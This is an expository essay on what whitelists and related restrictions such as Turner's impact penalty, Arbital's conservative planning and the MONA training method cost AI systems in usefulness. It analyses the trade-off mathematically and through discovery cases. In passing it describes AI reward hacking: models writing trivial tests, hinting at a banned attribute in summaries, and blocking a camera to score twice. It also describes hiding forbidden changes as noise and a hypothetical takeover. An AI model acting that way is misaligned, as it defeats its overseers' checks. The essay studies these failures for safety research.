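# The usefulness cost of whitelisting for AI that must find novel solutions

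## What a whitelist forbids, and the objection that it forbids too much

A whitelist is a list of what an AI may do or bring about, with everything else forbidden or penalised. A blacklist names only what an AI may not do and leaves everything else open. Both are old tools of computer security, where a company might let its machines run only named programs (a whitelist) or block only known viruses (a blacklist). Security engineers tend to prefer whitelists because they also keep out attacks nobody has thought of yet.

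A whitelist also excludes good ideas that nobody has thought of yet. People want advanced AI largely for such ideas: a drug for a disease that has none, a proof that mathematicians have missed, a cheaper way to make a battery. According to the objection, nobody could have listed these beforehand, so an AI that keeps to a strict list will never produce them. Developers and users who notice what they are missing will switch to less restricted rivals.

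An action or plan that is open to the AI but that the whitelist does not permit is an off-list option. The usefulness cost of a whitelist is the value of the best result available without it, minus the value of the best result available under it. If A is the set of everything the AI could do, W the part of A that is on the list, and V(x) the value of what comes of option x, then:

usefulness cost = (highest V(x) for any x in A) − (highest V(x) for any x in W)

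Since W is part of A, the usefulness cost can never be negative, and it is zero whenever W includes one of the best options. The cost depends on how good the best listed option is, so a list of a million options can lose nearly all the available usefulness even where a list of ten would lose none. The formula compares only the best available results, so it leaves out the reason for having a whitelist, which is that an AI without one may pick something far worse than the best.

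### Why list what is allowed

An optimizer is a system that searches for the plan that scores highest on some goal. If its designers bar one harmful plan, the next-highest scorer is often a similar plan that does similar harm. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an AI asked to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If the designers show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, it may learn to avoid botulinum but not ricin. If they add ricin to the bad examples, they still haven't ruled out radioactive iodine. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, started from the same problem, that designers cannot list everything bad an agent might do, and proposed instead to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else."

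### Burritos and conservative planning

Arbital's remedy is to make the AI learn a narrow idea of what people want. Suppose someone says yes to the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also allows −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and allows far fewer numbers, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" allows fewer still. The narrowest rule allows only the four numbers themselves. We can't tell from the answers alone which rule is right. A narrower rule allows fewer mistakes, but if the person would also have liked 23, every rule here except "odd numbers" wrongly excludes it.

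In the burrito example, the AI sees five burritos and five other things, and looks for a reasonably simple rule under which as few objects as possible count as burritos. A rule that allowed only the exact molecular arrangements of those five would be too narrow, because the AI could never make a sixth.

Conservative planning applies the same caution to methods, so the AI prefers plans that resemble those already approved. If asked for a burrito, it buys ingredients and cooks them rather than building nanomachinery to assemble one atom by atom. Arbital also describes a video game character that can fly but walks across the room because the human players in the examples walked. This is less strict than a whitelist because the AI looks for resemblance and prefers the familiar plan only when other things are equal, but a strong enough preference would have the same effect as a whitelist.

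Arbital's own examples show how whitelisting can make an AI less useful. In one, an AI has the goal of making people smile. A conservative planner with that goal would give people only drugs that already exist, such as heroin, and would not invent new ones. This is progress, as Arbital says, over the alternative under discussion, an AI that turns all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces. But in a pharmaceutical laboratory, the same restraint would defeat the purpose of using the planner, which is to find new drugs. Elsewhere the entry lists as a possible advantage that a sufficiently conservative AI might keep using familiar options even after large new regions of possible plans had opened up, which a critic of whitelists could cite as a drawback.

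Arbital denies that the aim is to cripple the AI. If an unusual plan looks better in other respects (perhaps the nanomachine is the method with the fewest side effects), the AI can flag the unusual step and ask a user to check it. The entry concedes that this has the usual problems of relying on a user's check.

### How Turner's whitelist works

Turner's post takes its title from a standard example in AI safety. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path, because its instructions give the vase no value. His whitelist adds a term to the robot's reward that penalizes breaking the vase, even though no one has mentioned vases.

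The agent begins by dividing what it perceives into objects. For each object it keeps a set of probabilities about what the thing is: 50% a chair, say, 30% a phone, 20% a computer. When it acts, these beliefs may shift. Suppose it was 90% sure that it was looking at a vase and 10% sure that it was looking at a heap of shards, and after a collision the figures have swapped. Then 0.8 of probability has moved from "vase" to "shards". The agent looks up that change on its whitelist, which it has learned from recordings of acceptable changes. If the change is there, it costs nothing. If not, the agent pays a penalty proportional to the probability that moved, and the penalty comes off its ordinary reward:

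new reward = old reward − penalty for changes not on the list

Direction counts, so permission to turn one thing into another is no permission to turn it back.

Two features of this design affect how much usefulness it gives up. First, the whitelist restricts effects rather than methods. A robot that finds a strange new route across the room incurs no penalty as long as no object turns into something else on the way. Novel methods are therefore penalized only if their effects are also novel. Second, the penalty is not an absolute ban, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. This allows some valuable options that aren't on the list, but also harmful ones whose reward is high enough.

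The list still has to come from somewhere, and one commenter on the post saw how quickly it grows. To let a robot paint any tile any colour, someone must permit red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on; ten colours already make ninety ordered pairs, and the recordings will not contain them all. If the agent fills the gaps by generalising, it might also conclude that because a red traffic light may turn green, a green one may turn red. Turner accepted that he did not see how to get reasonable generalisation of that sort. He did have a second version of the whitelist that goes some way towards it. Here the agent represents objects as points in a space where similar things lie close together, and a change from point p to point q costs more the further it lies from the nearest permitted change:

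dissimilarity = smallest value, over all permitted changes from s to e, of distance(p, s) + distance(q, e)

Painting a tile an unlisted colour would then carry a small penalty. A change unlike anything in the recordings would still carry the largest penalty, and an invention is likely to be that kind of change.

### The test in grid worlds

Turner tried the first version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than five squares by five. He compared an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how much reward each move leads to, with the same kind of agent given a whitelist. Both earned reward for reaching a goal square as fast as possible, and this reward did not depend on whether they broke objects. To imitate imperfect sensors, he set the agents' confidence in each object's true identity at 0.8 on average, with varying amounts of random noise.

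The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. At what Turner calls reasonable levels of noise, the whitelisted agent finished every level and broke nothing. As the noise increased, it failed up to about ten of the hundred levels, while the ordinary agent failed none. Whitelisting therefore made the agent slightly less useful even here, presumably because a noisy sensor can make a harmless move look like a forbidden change.

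This is encouraging evidence about side effects, on a very small scale, but it is almost no evidence about usefulness. The whitelisted agent could finish every level without breaking anything, so being careful meant taking a few extra steps at most. No level required a change that was missing from the list. Turner had also told the agents which kinds of object existed. A test of the objection would need tasks whose best solution requires a change that isn't on the list.

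### What Turner conceded

Turner acknowledged that an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior." Under the heading "Loss of Value", he also wrote that whitelisting could leave humanity stuck in "a tolerable yet sub-optimal future". The second loss is much more serious, because a missed opportunity is one plan that one agent does not carry out, while the inferior future would result from powerful AIs acting for years on a list that reflected what somebody thought of at the start.

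His own post also shows that the reassuring half of his first remark is too optimistic. He points out that his whitelist would not penalize passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, since the drive is still a drive, and that an agent could hide a forbidden change by making it slowly enough to pass for noise. He thought the most serious problem was what he called clinginess, in which the agent is also penalized for effects that other people go on to cause. In the comments, he gave the example of an agent that cures the sick. The whitelist allows curing people, but healthy people break things, and most of what they break is not on the list, so the agent would do best to cure its patients and then put them in stasis. Clinginess hurts usefulness as well as safety, since nearly any large benefit leads to further changes that nobody listed.

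Turner's answer to the lost value was expansion, or adding options to the whitelist after evidence that they are safe. If the agent notices that one forbidden change blocks a whole group of otherwise rewarding plans, it can ask a person to add that change to the list. Turner wanted the agent to be indifferent to the reply so that it would have no reason to manipulate the person. He acknowledged that people might approve the wrong things even with extreme care.

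### The objection of 2018

Two weeks after the whitelist post, Turner published a follow-up on clinginess. In the comments, he suggested a variant without a list, in which the agent would be penalized for any departure from what would have happened if it had done nothing. A commenter replied that in complex tasks, where people do not know exactly which actions they want, this would stop the agent from being useful or from "coming up with new unforeseen solutions", and that the same concern applied to whitelisting in general. The commenter added that it would help if the agent could ask about unlisted effects, or if a sufficiently useful action could earn enough reward to outweigh its penalty.

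Turner answered that this failure was "relatively benign, given querying". He worried more about the opposite failure, in which an intelligent agent pursues its goal without restraint while technically staying within the whitelist.

Calling the loss "benign" is fair as a comparison, because a drug that an AI fails to invent this year may still be found later, whereas some mistakes by a powerful AI would leave humanity no future. But asking a person for permission recovers the loss only on two conditions. First, the agent must search beyond its whitelist to find something to ask about, so the whitelist can restrict only what the agent does, not what it considers. Second, a person must be able to judge the request. A person can easily decide whether an agent may paint the tiles, but would struggle to decide whether it may release a molecule that works by a mechanism no pharmacologist has described,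 and that novelty is also what makes the molecule valuable. Neither party to the exchange had data on how often real requests would be this hard to judge.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the objection runs as follows.

1. **The best solutions are often unforeseen.** Theory can say whether such solutions should exist in a rich domain, meaning a field with too many and too irregular strategies for people to survey or bound in advance. How often AI systems actually find them is a question for the record of AI discoveries.
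2. **Whitelists contain only what people foresaw.** The evidence here is in the lists themselves: what people write on them, and whether known discoveries would have fitted.
3. **The loss is large.** Controlled experiments bear on this most directly. Researchers run the same agent with and without a restriction and compare its task success rate, the share of benchmark tasks it completes (papers on agent security call this utility). The measure has a blind spot, because a benchmark consists of tasks that somebody thought to set, usually with a solution that somebody already knew.
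4. **Those who bear the loss will defect.** Competitive defection means dropping a safeguard because rivals without it gain an advantage. What counts as evidence is conduct: the permissions that users grant to the agents they work with, and what developers do when a competitor offers fewer restrictions.

A person can accept the first two premises and still favour whitelists, because together they show only that a whitelist sometimes makes an AI less useful. A modest loss of usefulness may be well worth accepting for protection against a catastrophe. The argument about value therefore depends on the third premise. The argument about competition can work without a real loss, since customers may leave if they merely believe there is one.

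Turner later gave a version of the fourth premise in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (2019), a list of doubts about the family of penalties on change to which his whitelist belongs. He wrote that competitive and social pressure encourages people to cut corners on safety measures, especially those that add overhead in computing, implementation time and training time. He also suspected that it might be much harder to get low-impact agents to do useful things. He added that in a world where people can build powerful AI but cannot yet align it, one person discarding the measure would be enough for catastrophe, however many others kept it. But he wrote the list in five minutes, mixing his own views with ones he thought a sensible critic might hold, so it records an expectation without offering evidence for it.

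### Three degrees of strictness

Whether a whitelist contains only what people foresaw depends on what it lists. For example, an AI might be asked to design a drug for a disease that has no treatment.

The AI's owners might whitelist only its output channels. The AI could search however it liked, but it could deliver its result only as a file that gives a molecule's structure and the steps for making it, and chemists would read the file before anyone made anything. It could not write to suppliers or operate a laboratory robot. This whitelist excludes no molecules, so it doesn't limit the design, but it slows the work because people have to carry out every round of experiments. It also gives weak protection, since a file can describe a nerve agent as easily as a medicine, and safety depends on the chemists recognizing the difference.

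They might instead list building blocks. Suppose chemists approve 1,000 molecular fragments and one way of joining them, and let the AI combine them freely. There are a billion possible chains of just three fragments, and no chemist has ever considered nearly all of them. So the claim that a list holds only what its writers foresaw is false as stated. Turner's whitelist works somewhat like this, since an agent that may turn a into b and b into c can get from a to c even though nobody listed that change. The AI still can't make any drug that needs a fragment or a reaction missing from the list. The list is also less safe than the word "approved" suggests, because harmless fragments can join into a poisonous molecule.

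The strictest whitelist is a list of approved precedents, which lets the AI propose only drugs that regulators have already passed. If the list names drugs but not their uses, the AI might still make a real and unforeseen discovery, such as that an old heart medicine works against the new disease. If the list pairs each drug with the disease it treats, even that is forbidden. Either way, the AI can't propose a new molecule, however good, so the objection applies fully. This is Arbital's rule of existing drugs only, applied to a task that calls for invention. This rule also provides the most safety, because every drug on the list has a record of what happened to the people who took it.

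## How much value a whitelist gives up in theory

A list of approved drugs gives up no value if the best possible drug is already on it. The objection to whitelists therefore depends on some reason to believe that better solutions exist and that the people who write the list would miss them. Nobody can give a current example, because anyone who could would already have thought of it, so the argument has to start from what people do and don't know about the domains in which an AI works.

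### Why people should expect to miss good solutions

A domain is rich if it is too large and irregular for people to survey or bound, and some domains are richer than others. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a child can learn every position that matters. Chess is richer, and the human brain, the Internet and the physical world are richer still.

An AI is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot think of every strategy it might use there, usually because it is more intelligent than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Similarly, writing a short whitelist that always included a superior player's best move would take most of the skill needed to find that move.

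A less intelligent program can also surprise people by searching a part of the domain that they find hard to search. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description, so the objection doesn't depend on superintelligence.

People sometimes miss a solution because they lack knowledge rather than intelligence. Someone from the tenth century, asked to guess how people a thousand years later would cool their houses, might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. Both would work, but the person would not suggest an air conditioner. Even with the complete blueprint, they would not recognise it as an answer, because they don't know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can win in this way, with options that people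 did not imagine and would not understand from a glimpse in advance.

In such a case, asking permission doesn't help the AI. The tenth-century householder, shown the blueprint, would sincerely say the machine is useless. To change their mind, somebody must run the machine or teach them the physics. A strict whitelist forbids running it, and a lesson from the AI is reliable only to the extent that the AI is honest.

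People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people today, so it would be an odd coincidence if ours were the first generation with nothing of this sort left to learn. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a similar point about AI trained on human thought. Such an AI might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits five thousand years ago, God a thousand years ago, and Newtonian mechanics three hundred years ago. People had to run experiments to get past each view.

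Silver and Sutton, who both work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), conclude that having experts score an AI's actions before seeing the consequences usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". The AI cannot learn a strategy that the experts underrate. A whitelist also relies on judging actions in advance, but it is stricter because it blocks any action not on the list, while an AI scored by experts can still try actions they would score badly. Silver and Sutton argue for a research programme and report no measurements, so their essay gives a reason to expect a ceiling but doesn't show how low it is.

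### Domains that people understand well

In some domains, people know enough to rule out surprises. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a person who knows the basic strategy. Chemists understand reactions well enough to be confident that no mixture of non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold, so a superintelligence would not find one either. Astronomy offers weak evidence about physics as a whole, since an undiscovered way to travel faster than light would make it harder to explain why we see no sign of visitors from other stars.

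With this kind of knowledge, people can put an upper limit on the value a whitelist gives up. If they can prove that no option is worth more than some amount B, the whitelist gives up at most B minus the value of the best listed option. Suppose an engineer knows that thermodynamics caps the efficiency of a certain engine at 60%, and the approved designs already reach 55%. Unlisted designs can then add at most five percentage points, so a whitelist of approved designs gives up little.

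Knowing what is impossible doesn't usually show how much better a new solution could be, though. The chemistry that rules out making gold from lead still allows an enormous number of molecules, and it doesn't show how close the existing drugs for a disease are to the best possible one.

A domain can also be less closed than it looks. A program that plays chess against a real person could in principle bribe the opponent or switch the pieces unseen. Arbital describes a hypothetical noughts-and-crosses player that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent in the face. The game is a small, well-understood domain only as long as the player keeps to the permitted moves. The rules are themselves a very successful whitelist, and nobody who wants a good game loses anything when they exclude tactics like these.

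### How the cost depends on the spread of values

Even if better options exist off the list, they may be only slightly better. How much usefulness a whitelist gives up depends on how the values of the options are distributed.

Suppose an AI has a million options with independent values, and its whitelist contains a random 1% of them. The AI always finds the best option it is allowed to take. Consider three possible distributions of these values.

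- **Uniform.** Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On average, n options divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the expected best is n / (n + 1).
- **Exponential, with a mean of 1.** High values are rare, and each further step up is rarer by the same factor. The expected best of n options is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln(n) + 0.58.
- **Pareto, with a tail index of 2.** The chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Very high values are uncommon but far less so than under the exponential distribution. The expected best of n options is about √(πn).

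| Distribution | Expected best of all 1,000,000 | Expected best of the 10,000 listed | Share lost | List needed to keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.01% | 9 options |
| Exponential | 14.4 | 9.8 | 32% | about 237,000 options |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | about 1,772 | about 177 | 90% | about 810,000 options |

With uniform values, a list of nine random options does nearly as well as the full million. Having a hundred times as many options adds ln(100), or about 4.6, to the expected best value if values are exponential, and multiplies it by √100, or 10, if they are Pareto.

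The best option has the same 1% chance of being on the list in every row of the table, but how much the AI loses by taking a lower-ranked option depends on the distribution. Under the uniform distribution, the best option beats the runner-up by about a millionth on average. Under the exponential distribution, the expected values of the two are 14.4 and 13.4. Under this Pareto distribution, they are about 1,772 and 886, so an AI that has to take the runner-up loses about half the value.

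The loss also depends on the tail index. If the whitelist contains a share p of the options and the tail index is a, the AI keeps about p^(1/a) of the value. With 1% of options listed, the AI loses about 78% of the value if the index is 3 and about 37% if it is 10.

Many everyday tasks resemble the uniform case. An AI that books a flight or reconciles two spreadsheets soon finishes the job, and a cleverer solution adds nothing. The search for a new drug looks more like the Pareto case, because most candidates are worthless and a rare one may be worth more than all the others together. If so, whitelists give up the least value on routine work and the most on the work that people most want advanced AI to do. This is a plausible guess, but the arithmetic can't confirm it.

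### Lists that people choose

People whitelist the options they expect to work rather than choosing at random, so if they judge well, the loss is much smaller than the table suggests. It depends on how many of the very best options they include. Suppose they recognise and list half of the 10,000 best options, then fill the rest of the list with mediocre ones. The whitelist still contains only 1% of all options, but the expected loss falls to about 5% in the exponential case and 29% in the Pareto case.

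People choosing a whitelist can also do worse than chance if the best options tend to look wrong, as the air conditioner would have in the tenth century. A random list would include about a hundred of the best 10,000 options, but theirs might include only ten. The expected loss would then be about 48% with exponential values and 97% with Pareto values. Careful selection therefore reduces the loss only in domains where good solutions look good.

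The example also assumed that the options are independent, so knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of another. Real options come in families. A hundred slight variants of a molecule may all work about equally well, so a chemist who has one of them loses little by not having the others. Suppose the million options fall into 10,000 families of 100, and all members of a family are worth the same. A random list of 10,000 options then includes at least one member of about 63% of the families, and the loss in the Pareto case drops from 90% to about 20%.

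People don't spread their approval evenly over families, however. If they approve every member of the 100 families they know best, the list is just as long and the loss returns to 90%. A whitelist therefore loses less value if it includes one or two examples of many kinds of solution rather than many variations on a familiar kind. This is a problem for safety, because people have the least experience with the unfamiliar kinds.

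Finally, the AI in the example could find the best of a million options. An AI with time to examine only 10,000 would do just as well, on average, by working through the random list as by sampling freely. A whitelist may therefore give up no value when people first adopt it and a lot of value later, even if the list stays the same, because the AI has become better at searching.

### Short lists and endless combinations

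All these examples treat a whitelist as a list of finished solutions. A list of building blocks, such as the chemists' molecular fragments, allows far more solutions than it has entries. With b permitted steps and plans k steps long, there can be as many as b to the power of k plans. In Go, the rules about where a player may put a stone on the board's 361 points fit on a page, but there are more than 10²⁵ ways to play the first ten moves. Anyone who knows the rules can quickly check that a move is legal, even though nobody can list all the strategies that legal moves make possible.

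Kurt Gödel proved that in first-order logic, the standard logical language of mathematics, a short fixed list of inference rules is enough to derive every statement that follows from a given set of axioms. A mathematician or a machine restricted to those rules may need longer proofs but can still prove every theorem of those axioms.

This counts against part of Silver and Sutton's argument, or at least against using it to condemn all whitelists. Two of the systems they praise for going beyond human knowledge followed rules written by people. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go using only legal moves. AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more with a formal proving system, which accepts only valid steps. The ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe comes from people judging strategies, and in these systems people had judged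 only the individual steps in advance.

A whitelist of building blocks can still give up a lot of value, because the blocks may be the wrong ones. For example, an AI allowed only to add even numbers can make infinitely many numbers but never 7. Similarly, the number of molecules that a chemist's list allows is no evidence that the list includes the one that works.

A whitelist's building blocks can also be too flexible. A computer processor carries out only a fixed list of instructions, but every program that runs on it, including every virus, is a combination of those instructions. As a whitelist, the instruction set gives up no usefulness and provides no protection. Go and formal proof avoid this problem because no legal combination of moves or inferences does any harm. At worst, the moves lose a game and the inferences prove nothing useful. In medicine or finance, a list of steps rich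 enough to allow unforeseen cures or savings will usually allow some unforeseen disasters too.

### Unforeseen disasters

An AI chooses whatever scores highest on its objective. If the objective is wrong, that may not be the best option available.

Suppose that ten of the million options in the exponential example are disasters, but a flaw in the objective makes them look better than all the others. An AI that can choose any option will pick a disaster every time. A random whitelist of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. If it includes none, the AI picks an option worth about 9.8. By the formula, the whitelist gives up 4.6 in value, but without it the AI would have picked a disaster, not an option worth 14.4. Having people select the whitelist helps further if they can recognise disasters, although they may just as easily approve a disaster that no one would recognise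 as leave out a good idea.

Heavy tails make this worse. If harms follow the same Pareto distribution as benefits, the best of all the options is about ten times as good as the best on a random 1% list, and the worst is about ten times as bad as the worst on that list. If some off-list options are enormously valuable because the world is rich and surprising, we should expect others to be enormously harmful for the same reason.

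Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method around this trade-off. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI for how a whole sequence of actions turns out, so the AI may learn long plans that no person understands. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each action earns only two things:

reward for an action = its immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later

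The overseer must score each action without seeing what it leads to, so training doesn't reward the AI for plans whose merits the overseer can't see. This method differs from a whitelist because the overseer scores actions instead of listing them, but it gives up much the same thing, which is excellent plans that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think that an AI trained this way would find it difficult or impossible to learn Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it proved brilliant. They add that surprise was harmless there because the reward in Go is exactly right. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling plan could be a discovery or could be exploiting the error, and people cannot always tell which.

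In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the programming easy. It earned more reward than a model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. In another experiment, the model assessed invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always matched the right answer, while their cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. After ordinary training, it hinted at nationality through the tone of the summary and scored higher than it could have honestly. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

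Measured by reward, the restriction reduced usefulness in both cases, but in the programming experiment it led to better programs. This doesn't contradict the rule that the usefulness cost is never negative, since both models could have written good programs and only ordinary training steered away from them. Farquhar and colleagues built each task around a loophole, however, and these two tasks were only two steps long. The experiments show that a restriction can improve results when the objective is flawed, but not how often real objectives are flawed enough for that to happen.

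A third experiment, in a grid world, allowed longer plans. The AI earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a block going in. An AI that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera so that it could score with both. An AI that looked only one step ahead did not cheat, but when the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, it needed to look further ahead to do well. Even with very poor estimates, it performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon. In this small world, the best policy therefore lay between full freedom and the tightest restriction.

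Two theorems in the same paper help explain where the lost value goes. If the overseer's estimates equal the true value of each action, assuming the best possible actions follow, MONA finds an optimal plan and loses nothing. If the estimates equal the value of each action assuming a human expert takes over afterwards, the AI does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because at each step it takes either the expert's action or one with a better expected result. Human approval therefore need not limit an AI to human performance. But the no-loss result requires an overseer who already knows how good every action is, and the householder with the blueprint doesn't know that.

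### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, had earlier raised a more general difficulty. It concerns impact measures, which are penalties on change such as Turner's whitelist. Shah argued that such a measure will struggle to meet three requirements at once:

- **Objectivity:** it does not depend on human values.
- **Safety:** it prevents every catastrophic plan.
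- **Usefulness:** it leaves the AI able to do useful things.

It is easy to imagine a measure with any two of the three properties of objectivity, safety and usefulness. A penalty high enough to stop every action is objective and safe, but it leaves the AI unable to do anything. A useful AI has to be allowed to cause some large changes. Curing a disease and spreading one both alter millions of bodies, so a measure that ignores what people want has trouble allowing the cure while forbidding the epidemic.

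Shah said that he had not proved this and did not think his argument was strong enough that everyone should accept it, but he wanted anyone proposing a new measure to explain how it avoided the problem. Turner, who was defending a later measure of his own, warned that people easily mistake "I don't see how to do this" for "nobody can do this", and that researchers had spent very little time trying.

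In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind largely agreed with Shah. She thought it probably impossible to build an impact measure that is useful and takes no account of human values. She mentioned the case of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If it is ordinary water, nobody minds, but if the water is special in some way, the spill matters, and the agent can't tell the difference without knowing something about what people care about. (She wasn't sure how much she liked the example.)

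Krakovna also thought that objectivity might not be very important. Designers can build human preferences into a measure, for instance by giving more weight to some of the possibilities the agent should keep open. This might be no easier than teaching an AI human values in general. Krakovna was uncertain about that, but she saw a possible advantage in handling side effects in a separate part of the objective, which people might find easier to inspect.

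A whitelist written by people gives up objectivity. When they put "cure" on the list and leave "infect" off it, they use their own values to separate two equally large changes. Whitelists therefore avoid the hardest part of Shah's problem, but the list contains human judgements only about the changes its writers considered, and it forbids all others by default.

The most optimistic reply is that safety and usefulness conflict less often than Shah suggests, because many constraints remove harmful routes without blocking the task. For example, an AI that runs a paperclip factory would have to do things to seize control of the world that making paperclips doesn't require, such as disabling armies. Its owners can forbid those things, limit the order to a million paperclips, and set a budget and a deadline. The factory would run much as before, but a takeover would be far more difficult. Krakovna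 described a smaller case, in which an agent's shortest path to its goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. An agent penalized for cutting off future possibilities should push the box another way and still reach the goal.

This reply is convincing for paperclips, where the useful plan and the harmful plan have few steps in common. It is weaker when the plans overlap, because the laboratory work that leads to a new medicine may also lead to a poison, and no list of permitted steps will separate them. Some constraints also hinder ambitious tasks more than simple ones. An AI that considers only the next minute can make paperclips, but it can't plan ten years of research. And several of the factory's constraints are really a blacklist, so they don't rule out harmful plans that nobody thought to forbid.

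Farquhar and colleagues call it a sensible precaution to restrict an AI to low-risk actions. For example, an AI that manages a data centre might have complete freedom within limits that its engineers know to be safe. But they don't expect this approach to work for general-purpose AI, because in the wider world there are usually very many ways to do anything, and it is hard to draw a boundary that keeps out only the dangerous ones.

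## What AI's unexpected discoveries required

If the best solutions lie beyond anything people would think to list, a whitelist should rule out many of the discoveries that AI systems have already made. To test this against known cases, we can ask what people fixed before each search began, what turned out to be new, and who or what checked it. We can also ask which whitelist would have stopped the discovery: one that restricts only the AI's output channel, one that lists building blocks, or one that lists approved precedents.

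Someone who favours whitelists might predict that the content of a celebrated discovery will be new, but that the AI will have delivered it through a narrow channel, such as a move on a board or the text of a proof, to a checker that seldom makes mistakes. Where that holds, a whitelist would have blocked the discovery only if it were a list of precedents.

### Go moves, an antenna and a strange circuit

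AlphaGo played move 37 in March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. It had learned first from human games and then by playing itself, and it estimated the chance that a human would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could only choose legal points on the board, and only the rest of the game showed that this one was good. A whitelist of moves that professionals would have approved in that position would have excluded move 37.

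DeepMind, which developed AlphaGo, trained a successor called AlphaGo Zero (2017) with the rules of Go and no human games. After three days of playing itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This shows that a program could reach that level without human examples, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better design, so the score doesn't isolate how much those examples had limited the earlier version.

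For the Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006, NASA researchers used a program to evolve an antenna. The program built candidates from simple operations, such as extending or bending a wire. A simulator scored how well each would radiate, and the program varied the best ones and tried again. The winning design looked like a mangled paper clip. Engineers built and measured it before it flew. Restricting the program to simple wire operations still allowed this design, but a whitelist of antenna designs already in use would have excluded it.

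In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He let an evolutionary algorithm arrange 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, without a clock to keep them in step, and tested every candidate on the real chip. The winning circuit worked less well when he disabled a few cells that had no wired path to the output, so those cells must have been acting through some physical effect that ordinary digital design ignores. The circuit also did worse on another part of the chip and at other temperatures.

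Thompson had fixed the building blocks, but the circuit still used effects he didn't have in mind. A list of approved ways for cells to interact would have blocked that circuit. His test reliably showed whether that chip could tell those tones apart at the time, but it didn't reveal that the design would fail elsewhere.

### AlphaEvolve's evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs and scores each candidate. Language models propose edits, and the system stores the promising programs with their scores and shows some of them to the models when it asks for the next edits. Because programs survive based on their scores, the system can keep an idea that nobody foresaw and filter out a model's confident mistakes.

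AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. It works even when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4×4 case to 49. Checking such a method is routine algebra that only involves expanding the products and confirming that all 16 entries are correct.

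A list of known algorithms would have blocked this result. A list of building blocks might have blocked it too, if it had allowed only real numbers, because AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers in intermediate steps. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method that also needs 48 multiplications but uses no complex numbers. The real-number list would therefore have excluded AlphaEvolve's method but allowed an equally short one, although nobody knew that when AlphaEvolve began.

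The same loop has produced engineering results. Google reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The evaluator was a simulator of the data centres, and the rule was short enough for engineers to read before they used it.

### Proofs under two whitelists

Most of the striking cases of 2026 come from mathematics, largely because of Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write proofs that a computer can check step by step. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used Lean for the best-controlled test so far. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of questions posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five AI models got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget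 of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

The models worked inside a container with no network connection. They could run any command there and consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but only the text of a proposed proof left the container. A program called Comparator accepted the proof only if it established exactly the given statement, or its negation, from Lean's three standard axioms.

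The models worked under whitelists of output channels and building blocks. The list of axioms shows why engineers like whitelists. Lean has a placeholder that lets an author skip a step, and a shortcut that trusts the compiler instead of Lean's small core checker. Each introduces an axiom that isn't on the list, so Comparator rejects both without needing a rule against either.

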